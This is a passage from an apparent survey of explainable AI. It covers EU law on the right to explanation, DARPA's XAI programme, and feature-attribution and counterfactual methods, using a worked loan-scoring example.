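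Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles objected that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, for example to contest the decision, and that this often requires more than a general description. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that explanation was the right remedy. They thought that people with a data protection grievance mostly want something done about it, and that outside audits might help them more than explanations would.

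The GDPR probably strengthened the revival rather than starting it. Researchers were already working on interpretability when Goodman and Flaxman, the regulation's best-known interpreters, first presented their paper at a 2016 workshop on human interpretability in machine learning. The law probably gave those researchers a better argument for funding and attention, whether or not Wachter and colleagues were right.

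### The EU Court's answer in 2025

The dispute over the text continued until a case about a phone contract reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit. An Austrian court found that she had not received meaningful information. Another court, which had to enforce that decision, asked an expert what the agency should hand over. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and other people's scores from the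 six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people a "genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it reached. It argued mainly from purpose, since people have a right to contest an automated decision and cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The ruling is close to Selbst and Powles's position, and it means that Wachter and colleagues' narrow reading of Article 15 is no longer the law. Their point about scope still partly holds, because the right depends on a solely automated decision with significant effects. However, in the earlier *SCHUFA* case the Court had ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

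The Court required the organisation to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", concisely and in plain terms, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this requirement, but the organisation must still give an explanation when the procedure is complex. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. In CK's case, the agency also has to explain why the score it disclosed differed from the one that lost her the contract.

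An organisation that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then balances the competing interests case by case. An Austrian rule normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR. If Wisconsin had required the same disclosure to a court, Loomis could at least have asked a judge to examine the weights.

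The ruling requires an explanation to be short enough for a phone customer to follow and to describe what the system actually did. Meeting both requirements is manageable for a points-based scorecard, but they can conflict for a large neural network, because a short account of one is normally an approximation. The judgment does not include a test for how close that approximation must be.

### Article 86 and IEEE 7001

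The EU's AI Act of 2024 added a right to explanation in its binding text. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* reproduces the current version. The right applies when an organisation using an AI system, called a deployer, makes a decision about a person based on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one that assesses creditworthiness or screens job applicants. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

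Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it could help a job applicant whom a manager rejected after reading a score. But it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion piece for AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that it may therefore remain secondary to the GDPR. CK, for instance, would gain little from Article 86.

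It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in a different chapter and is not among the postponed provisions, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. However, the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027 and there is nothing to explain. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists, and a court may have to decide. Older systems could remain exempt for longer, because the Act covers most high-risk systems already in use by the new date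 only if their design later changes significantly.

In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7001, a more detailed, voluntary standard for the transparency of autonomous systems. It covers robots and driverless cars as well as software such as medical diagnosis programs. It distinguishes five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers. For each audience it defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5, which designers can use to specify a new system or assess an existing one. For users, the low levels require documentation and training material. At level 3 the user can ask the system why it has just done something, and at level 4 what it would do in a hypothetical situation. Accident investigators depend more on recorded data. The standard suits machines that act over time better than the GDPR does, because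 the GDPR is concerned with decisions about a person.

The revival was under way by 2016, so these later developments cannot have caused it. They can keep the demand going, and they affect what kind of explanation organisations will pay for.

### The analyst's signature

The military's interest in explainable AI began with the software's user in mind. David Gunning, who managed DARPA's explainable AI programme, told TechTalks about a US intelligence analyst whose software recommended items for further investigation. She had to put her name on any recommendation that went forward and would get the blame if it was a mistake, but the software gave her no reasons by which to judge it.

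Gunning and Aha describe why such judgements are hard. The algorithms raise many false alarms, and the patterns in the data drift over time, so software that was reliable last year may not be now. The analyst also has to decide whether an item supports her hypothesis or counts against it. She needs to know when to overrule the software, whereas Loomis and CK were contesting decisions about themselves. DARPA therefore asked for systems that could explain their reasoning, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they would behave in future, which is more than any court has required for a loan applicant.

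The programme's other concern was autonomous vehicles and similar machines, for which DARPA was planning ahead. Gunning told TechTalks that the problem was not yet visible in the field because autonomous systems trained with deep learning were not yet used there.

One analyst's complaint, as recalled by the programme's own manager, is not enough to establish how common the problem was, but the effect of the funding is clearer. DARPA called for proposals in 2016, and from May 2017 it funded 11 teams to build explainable systems and another to study the psychology of explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a set of slides on the programme's progress, lists dozens of university and company researchers paid to work on the subject. The slides also reproduce 14 press headlines about explainable AI from April to November 2017. Gunning presumably chose them to make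 a point, but five mention DARPA, which shows that the programme itself had become news.

Existing research also influenced DARPA. Gunning and Aha write that the agency based its strategies on promising research of the time, including a method published in 2016 for explaining any model from its inputs and outputs. DARPA enlarged a field that already existed. It also helped to popularise a name for the field, which makes the growth harder to measure.

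### Counting the papers

For *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, Jacovi (2023) collected 5,199 papers published up to the end of 2022. He first searched for papers with at least two of 20 keywords, such as "explainable AI", "saliency" and "feature importance", in the title or abstract. This search found 3,101 papers, and 99 of a random sample of 100 were relevant. Most of the rest came from existing reading lists and the citations of papers already found.

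The number of papers rises each year, and most are in computer science. Outside computer science, the biggest jumps came in 2016, 2018 and 2021, and they remain when Jacovi leaves out medicine, which grew exponentially. The share of papers with authors from different fields also rises, excluding 2016 as an outlier. Mathematics, psychology, engineering and business are also noticeably represented.

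Citations between these fields are uneven. Computer scientists who write about explanation cite psychologists more than psychologists cite them, and medical researchers cite computer scientists far more than computer scientists cite medical researchers. Papers from biology, engineering and law get a relatively large share of their citations from outside explainable AI, while papers from psychology, business and philosophy get more of theirs from within it.

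Law is the most lopsided case, with a single article, *Accountable Algorithms*, receiving 44.4% of the citations that computer scientists in the collection make to legal papers. The listed percentages are all consistent with a total of only 54 citations, so the computer scientists rarely cite legal papers. This is weak evidence against law as a driving force, however, because the database misclassifies some relevant papers. It lists Goodman and Flaxman's article on the GDPR under mathematics, where it is the third most cited paper among the mathematicians. It lists a rejoinder to ProPublica's COMPAS investigation under psychology, along with two technical papers on neural networks. These errors affect any finding about who cites whom, including the one about psychology.

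The keyword search probably also counts some relabelled work as growth. Jacovi acknowledges that the terminology is much younger than the research, and that the search favours influential papers, computer science and authors who use the current terms. A cardiologist who added "explainable AI" to an abstract in 2018, for example, might have written much the same paper in 2014 using a different term.

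The jumps in the number of papers are hard to attribute to particular events. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, the same year as *Machine Bias*, *Loomis* and DARPA's call for proposals, so the timing does not help to choose between them. The regulation took effect in 2018. Many papers published in 2016 must also have been under way before any of these events. In fields with few papers, a modest number of extra ones produces a large percentage increase. The 2021 jump has no equally obvious trigger, although it is easy to find a candidate in hindsight, such as the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act that April.

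*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024, and found that researchers in all five subfields studied drew increasingly on other disciplines. Explainable AI may have spread into medicine and engineering largely because AI in general did. The study doesn't count explainability papers separately, and it groups years into five-year periods, so it cannot show whether 2016, 2018 or 2021 was unusual.

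A better test would compare groups exposed to different causes, such as European and American researchers before and after the GDPR. Jacovi's public data includes authors and years, but not countries or funders. Gunning's slides name the researchers on DARPA's teams, so somebody could check how many had published on explanation before the agency began funding it.

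## Methods for explaining a single trained model, 2013 to 2018

Most of the methods that people associate with explainable AI appeared between December 2013 and the end of 2017. Nearly all of them are post-hoc, and many are local feature attributions, which divide one output among the input features as numerical contributions. Two such methods can give different numbers for the same output without either being wrong, because they compute different things. The differences are easiest to see in a model small enough to work out by hand.

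Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula

$$\text{score} = 10 + 20A + 10B + 30AB$$

where $A$ is 1 for an applicant with a permanent job and 0 for anyone else, and $B$ is 1 for an applicant who has repaid every earlier loan on time. The lender approves scores of 50 or more. There are only four possible applicants:

| Permanent job ($A$) | Clean record ($B$) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
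| 0 | 0 | 10 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 70 | approve |

The last term of the formula makes it hard to divide the points between the features. Because of it, a clean record adds 40 points for someone with a permanent job but only 10 for someone without one. If the term were absent, $A$ would clearly contribute 20 points and $B$ 10, but someone has to decide how to credit the other 30 points, which neither feature adds alone. Trained networks contain many such interactions.

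### Gradients and baselines

The simplest method needs only calculus. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to a network that sorted ImageNet photographs. If the score for "cat" were a weighted sum of pixels, the weights would show how much each pixel matters. A deep network does not compute a weighted sum, but very close to any one image $I_0$ it behaves roughly as if it did:

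$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score for category $c$, and $w$ is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each pixel. A saliency map shows the absolute value of each pixel's gradient. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, produces the whole map.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the brightest pixels in their maps to lie on the object. They used the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, and all five of their guesses were wrong for 46.4% of the test images. The winner's figure was 29.9%, but the winner had trained on the positions of objects, whereas Simonyan and colleagues had trained their network only on category labels. The maps therefore did indicate where the object was, though not very precisely.

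If $A$ and $B$ are treated as continuous, the gradient of the loan score is $20 + 30B$ for $A$ and $10 + 30A$ for $B$. For the approved applicant at (1,1), these values are 50 and 40. They add up to 90, although the score is 70, because they are rates of change, not shares of the score.

A gradient can also be zero for a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0. A lender's model could behave like this if income above some level no longer raised an applicant's score. Judging by the gradient, income would then appear irrelevant for a well-paid applicant.

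Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$. For a model $F$ and feature $i$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With (0,0) as the baseline for the loan score, the line to (1,1) runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. Along this line, the gradient for $A$ is $20 + 30\alpha$, which averages 35, and the gradient for $B$ averages 25. The two averages add up to 60, the difference between the applicant's 70 points and the baseline's 10. Attributions from integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and for the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

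Sundararajan, Taly and Yan derived integrated gradients from axioms because every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish a bad explanation from a bad model, or from the effects of feeding the model unnatural inputs. One axiom requires that if the input and a baseline input differ in a single feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets some credit. Another, implementation invariance, requires that two networks with the same outputs for every input get the same attributions, even if their internals differ. Adding a few more axioms leaves only methods that integrate gradients along some path from the baseline to the input, and the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two features with identical roles.

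In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicted the activity of molecules, several atoms received identical attributions despite having different neighbours. They traced this to a flaw in the network's design, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. They also found that a network that classified questions treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

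The user has to choose the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for photographs, since it contains no objects, and a vector of zeros for text, although no text corresponds to it. However, because the formula multiplies by $x_i - x_i'$, a black pixel gets zero credit against a black baseline, even if the network recognises a dog mainly by its black nose.

### Sending the score back through the network

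*Layer-wise relevance propagation* is older than integrated gradients and works differently. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output as a quantity to hand back, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

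$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the output of neuron $i$ times the weight of its connection to $j$, and $z_j$ is the sum of these contributions plus a constant, $j$'s bias. The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the fraction from becoming very large when $z_j$ is close to zero. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) gives the intuition that a neuron is relevant if it contributes to other relevant neurons.

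This method requires the loan score to be written as a network. For inputs of 0 and 1, the product $AB$ equals $\max(0, A + B - 1)$, which a single hidden neuron can compute. At (1,1), the output of 70 divides into 20 for $A$, 10 for $B$, 30 for the hidden neuron and 10 for the constant. The hidden neuron receives 1 from $A$, 1 from $B$ and $-1$ from its own constant, so its 30 points divide into 30, 30 and $-30$. The totals are then 50 for $A$, 40 for $B$ and $-20$ for the two constants. Bach and colleagues allow the user to redistribute the constants' share. Splitting the hidden neuron's $-30$ equally between $A$ and $B$ lowers each feature's total by 15 points, to 35 and 25.

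Sundararajan and colleagues objected that relevance propagation violates implementation invariance, because its attributions depend on how a network is constructed. They built two small networks that produced identical outputs but subtracted a constant at different points in the calculation, and the method gave them different attributions. Whether this is a fault depends on what the explanation is for, since a developer might care how a network arranges its arithmetic but a customer does not.

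Relevance propagation could also reveal what a classifier had learned from its training photographs. Bach and colleagues applied it to an older type of image classifier, not a neural network, and found that blue sky seemed to count as evidence for an aeroplane. A cat classifier responded to wood and plaster that resembled fur. The method's heat maps, unlike saliency maps, distinguish evidence for a category from evidence against it.

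For photographs, a coarser picture can be more useful. A convolutional network, the usual type for images, contains layers of small maps, each of which records where in the picture some pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combine the maps of the last such layer, because its patterns are the closest to whole objects:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

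In this formula, $A^k$ is the $k$-th map (unrelated to the loan applicant's $A$), $Z$ is the number of cells in it, and $y^c$ is the score for category $c$. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is the average gradient of the score with respect to that map. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so only evidence for category $c$ remains. The networks they mainly used have maps of 14 by 14 cells, and software stretches the result over the photograph as a heat map.

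Grad-CAM improves on earlier maps because its result depends strongly on the category being explained. For a photograph with a cat and a dog, some earlier gradient methods produced almost the same picture for both categories, whereas Grad-CAM highlighted the cat for one and the dog for the other. Grad-CAM cannot explain the loan score, because that model has no spatial maps.

Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search. It reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test. Grad-CAM heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was mistaking female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The heat maps led the researchers to add male nurses and female doctors while keeping the number of pictures the same, and accuracy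 rose to 90%. Counting the men and women in the training set would also have revealed the imbalance.

### LIME: a simple model fitted nearby

These methods rely on a model's internals. LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", needs only inputs and outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit a simple surrogate model to the opaque one in the neighbourhood of a single input. To explain how a model classified an email, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words missing and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the model's output from which words are present. For photographs, it greys out random patches instead. Copies that resemble the original count for more:

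$$\xi(x) = \underset{g}{\arg\min}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

The opaque model is $f$ and the surrogate is $g$. Each altered copy is $z$, and $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that records which pieces of the original it still has. $D$ measures the copy's distance from the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the copy's weight falls with that distance. $\Omega$ penalises complexity, in most of the experiments by capping the number of words or patches in the explanation.

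For the applicant at (1,1), the four possible versions of the application have scores of 70, 30, 20 and 10. No formula of the form $a + bA + cB$ fits all four, so the weights determine which versions the formula fits badly. With equal weights, the best fit gives 35 for $A$ and 25 for $B$. If each change to the application halves the weight, it gives 40 and 30. As $\sigma$ shrinks further, the coefficients approach 50 and 40, which is the gradient again. The meaning of "local" therefore depends on the analyst's choice of $\sigma$, which a recipient cannot determine from the finished bar chart alone.

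Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted messages from old internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test messages. The explanations showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", which came from message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On a new collection of websites about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. A version trained on cleaned-up messages did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the websites (69.0%), so choosing by test accuracy would have meant choosing the classifier that did worse on new data.

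A linear surrogate on patches or words also cannot represent some reasons for a prediction. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", the label depends on the tone of the whole image, which LIME cannot show by weighting individual patches.

### The husky and the wolf

In LIME's best-known demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal.

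The participants were graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the image patches that had most influenced each prediction, and answered again. Three evaluators independently judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background, and the majority judgment was used.

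| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, especially in the second row. But no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. The fault was also easy for the method to show, since snow sits in visible patches. Because the classifier was bad, any reason for suspicion counted as an improvement. The result does not show whether the students would have kept their trust in a good classifier or noticed a less visible fault.

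### Shapley values and the choice of reference

LIME's weights were a reasonable guess. A year later, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed basing them on a theorem instead. They noticed that six existing methods, including LIME and relevance propagation, all produce explanations made up of a base value $\phi_0$ and one number $\phi_i$ for each feature that is present. They argued for setting these numbers by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. They called the result SHAP.

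Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already used Shapley values to explain classifiers, so the new part was mostly the unifying argument and faster ways to compute them. If $F$ is the set of features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known, then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The formula looks worse than it is. It reveals the features one at a time, notes how much the output changes with each, and averages over every possible order. For the applicant at (1,1), take (0,0) as the reference, so that an unknown feature counts as 0:

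- $A$ first: the score goes from 10 to 30 to 70, so $A$ adds 20 and $B$ adds 40.
- $B$ first: the score goes from 10 to 20 to 70, so $B$ adds 10 and $A$ adds 50.

The averages are 35 for $A$ and 25 for $B$. Each is the number of points the feature adds alone plus half of the 30 points from the interaction.

Lundberg and Lee require the contributions assigned to features to satisfy three properties. Local accuracy means that the base value and the contributions add up to the model's output. Missingness means that an absent feature has a contribution of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features, its contribution must not fall. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy all three.

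Lundberg and Lee also tested whether SHAP matches people's intuitions about assigning credit. In one story, three men earned money according to the best score any of them achieved, and their scores were 5, 4 and 0. The Shapley value divides the $5 as $3, $2 and nothing. In another, a sickness score was 2 for a patient with both fever and a cough, 5 for a patient with only one of them, and 0 otherwise. The way people divided the money and the sickness score agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This is modest support for using SHAP on a model with hundreds of inputs, because the stories had only two or three inputs and the samples were small (52 people for the first story and 30 for the second).

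*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees a unique answer only for a given $v$, and that it leaves the choice of $v$ open. For the loan score, choosing $v$ means deciding what to compare the applicant with.

Suppose the reference is instead (1,0), someone with a permanent job and a missed payment, who scores 30. Revealing the applicant's permanent job changes nothing, because the reference has one too, and revealing the clean record adds 40 in either order. So $A$ now gets 0 and $B$ gets 40.

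Both answers are correct. The first explains why the applicant scored 70 rather than 10, and the second explains why the applicant scored 70 rather than 30. An attribution explains a difference from a reference, so a bank that told this applicant "your job contributed 35 points" would also have to state the reference for the number to make sense.

In practice, SHAP usually compares an input with an average over many others. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), Lundberg and Lee originally defined $v(S)$ as the expected output given the known features, $E[f(z) \mid z_S]$. If half of all applicants have a permanent job, and half have a clean record regardless of job, the average score is 32.5. The applicant's other 37.5 points divide into 21.25 for the job ($A$) and 16.25 for the record ($B$). If instead the people with permanent jobs are exactly the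 people with clean records, knowing either fact reveals the other. The average score is then 40, and each feature gets 15. The job no longer gets more credit than the record because the population is different, even though the formula is the same.

To save time, Lundberg and Lee often assume that features are unrelated, which means that the software may test combinations that no real applicant has. Saving time matters because $M$ features have $2^M$ combinations. Their general-purpose shortcut, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with different weights:

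$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

$|z'|$ is the number of features present. The weight is infinite when all or none of the features are present, which forces the fitted formula to be exact in those two cases. For the loan score with (0,0) as the reference, the formula must give exactly 10 with neither feature present and 70 with both, and it misses the two cases with one feature present by equal amounts. The features' contributions are again 35 and 25.

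| Explanation of the applicant at (1,1) | $A$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 50 | 40 |
| LIME, with each change halving the weight | 40 | 30 |
| Shapley values or integrated gradients, reference (0,0) | 35 | 25 |
| Shapley values or integrated gradients, reference (1,0) | 0 | 40 |
| Shapley values, average applicant, $A$ and $B$ unrelated | 21.25 | 16.25 |
| Shapley values, average applicant, $A$ and $B$ always equal | 15 | 15 |

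Shapley values and integrated gradients can differ even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller number along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value splits the credit equally, because the minimum stays at zero unless both inputs increase. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective, so the axioms do not settle the choice between the methods.

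### What would have had to differ

A rejected loan applicant may have little use for these numbers. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) suggested telling such people what would have produced a different decision. Wachter and Mittelstadt had previously denied that the GDPR required explanations of individual decisions, but here they recommended giving counterfactual explanations for both favourable and unfavourable decisions.

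The applicant at (1,0) has a permanent job and a missed payment, and scores 30. Only an applicant at (1,1) gets a loan, so the counterfactual explanation is that $B$ would have had to be 1. An attribution from the reference (0,0) gives this applicant 20 for $A$ and 0 for $B$, since the applicant and the reference both have $B = 0$. Neither explanation is wrong, but an applicant who received only the attribution would not learn that the missed payment prevented the loan.

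For larger models, a computer has to search. Wachter and colleagues look for an input $x'$ that is close to the real input $x$ and has the desired output $y'$:

$$\underset{x'}{\arg\min}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x'), \qquad d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x_k'|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises straying from the original. The search starts with a small $\lambda$ and increases it until the output is close enough to $y'$. $\text{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature $k$ typically varies, so a change in a widely varying feature counts for less. Summing absolute differences also favours solutions that change few features, which shortens the explanations.

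Wachter and colleagues tried this on a network that predicted first-year law school grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. Even this toy network had 941 weights. They searched for what each student would have needed to get an average predicted grade. With a cruder measure of distance, the search returned a race of 0.3 for one student, although the data recorded race only as 0 for white and 1 for black. They then restricted race to those two values and adopted the distance above. The resulting explanation for one black student was that the network would have predicted an average grade if the student had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam.

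That explanation showed that the network depended on race, without anyone having to examine its weights. But the explanations for white students mentioned only the exam, so they would not have revealed this dependence to those students. A counterfactual explanation describes one way to reach a different outcome and can omit much about the model.

A counterfactual may also be poor advice. The method holds every other feature constant, but an applicant who changes jobs to earn more may lose points for having a new employer. It can also suggest a change that the applicant cannot make, such as undoing a missed payment. Wachter and colleagues knew that they were ignoring causal links between features, but argued that reliable causal models are very hard to build and that people could still use the explanations to check their data for errors. They also recommended giving several counterfactuals,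 since the closest one is not always the most useful.

### Concepts instead of pixels

A heat map can show that the stripes on one zebra mattered to a network's classification, but not whether stripes matter for zebras in general. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) wanted to test an idea like "striped" directly, even though it was not among the network's inputs or categories.

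The analyst collects photographs of striped things, along with some random photographs, and records how the neurons in one layer respond to each. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of responses. The direction perpendicular to its dividing boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the *concept activation vector* $v_C$. For each photograph $x$ of a zebra, the analyst calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the zebra score:

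$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C, \qquad \text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Here $f_l(x)$ stands for the responses of layer $l$, $h_k$ turns them into a score for category $k$, and $X_k$ is the set of photographs in that category. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which more "stripedness" would raise the zebra score. A TCAV score of 0.9 means that the effect is positive for nine in ten zebra photographs, but the effect could still be weak because TCAV ignores its size.

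Any set of photographs, even a meaningless one, will produce some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and discard the concept unless its scores differ reliably from 0.5. This check removed a spurious result that dots mattered for zebras. In two widely used networks, red mattered for fire engines, as expected, and the concept "female" was highly relevant to aprons.

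Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. For mild disease, TCAV gave a high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up, and the network often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give those aneurysms less weight for mild cases. A heat map could have marked the aneurysms in one photograph, but she would have had to look through many heat maps to see the pattern. However, TCAV can test only concepts that the analyst has already thought of.

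### Rule lists

While these methods were multiplying, other researchers were building models that needed no separate explanation. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, produced rule lists, which are chains of if-then statements that a person reads from the top until one applies. Their list for passengers on the *Titanic* has four lines:

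| Passenger | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Adult man | 21% |
| Otherwise, in third class | 44% |
| Otherwise, in first class | 96% |
| Anyone else | 88% |

The rules apply in order. The first gives men 21% whatever their ticket class, so the 44% for third class applies only to women and children.

Short rule lists are easy to read, but finding a good one is hard because the number of possible lists is enormous. Letham and colleagues first collect every short condition that applies to enough people. They then search through ordered selections of these conditions by repeatedly moving, adding or removing one, with a statistical preference for few rules and few conditions per rule. They applied the method to data on 12,586 patients with an irregular heartbeat, with 4,148 possible risk factors for stroke. They report that the resulting list was more accurate than an existing points score used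 by doctors and as easy to interpret.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) introduces CORELS, a method that can prove that no other rule list scores better on its chosen balance of accuracy and length. On ProPublica's data from Florida, its lists predicted reoffending within two years with 66.5% accuracy, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. Accuracy varied between test samples with a standard deviation of nearly two points, so the two were about equally accurate. This is still strong evidence against the idea that accuracy on such data requires a secret or complicated model. The lists were readable, but like COMPAS, they had much higher false positive rates for black defendants than for white ones.

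The lender in the loan example could also use a rule list that approves anyone with a permanent job and a clean record and refuses everyone else. This list reproduces all four decisions, and the applicant at (1,0) can see from it what was missing. It does not reproduce the scores, so it would not help a lender who uses them to set interest rates.

### Which methods people still use

All of these methods are old by the standards of machine learning, but several, most clearly SHAP, are still in common use in 2025 and 2026. *midr* (2025), which introduces a newer explanation tool, describes the Python library "shap" as the most widely recognised implementation. Much of SHAP's appeal comes from Tree SHAP, a fast version from 2018 for models made of decision trees, which are popular for tables of data like loan applications. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (July 2026) includes a checklist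 for reporting feature attributions, which suggests that people still produce them.

The evidence for the other methods is thinner. LIME is still a standard comparison, and it probably remains common in applied work because it works with any model. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients probably remain common for neural networks, particularly in medical imaging, while researchers more often use plain saliency maps as a baseline for newer methods. Counterfactual explanations have a legal reason to remain in use, because the EU's highest court suggested in 2025 that something very similar could satisfy the GDPR. Rule lists work much better on tables with meaningful columns than on photographs or text. Concept activation vectors are more specialised, but researchers who study the internals of language models still look for directions that correspond to concepts.

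## The DARPA programme and experiments with users, 2017 to 2026

The papers that introduced these methods did little testing with people. Neither LIME's husky experiment nor the tests of SHAP against human intuition measured whether explanations improve people's decisions.

DARPA paid for much more testing. According to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit, DARPA formulated its explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. DARPA's definition of explainable AI included conveying how a system will behave in future, which went well beyond what most methods of the time offered. For example, a user cannot predict from a heat map of one photograph which other photographs the network will get wrong.

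### Eleven teams and three strategies

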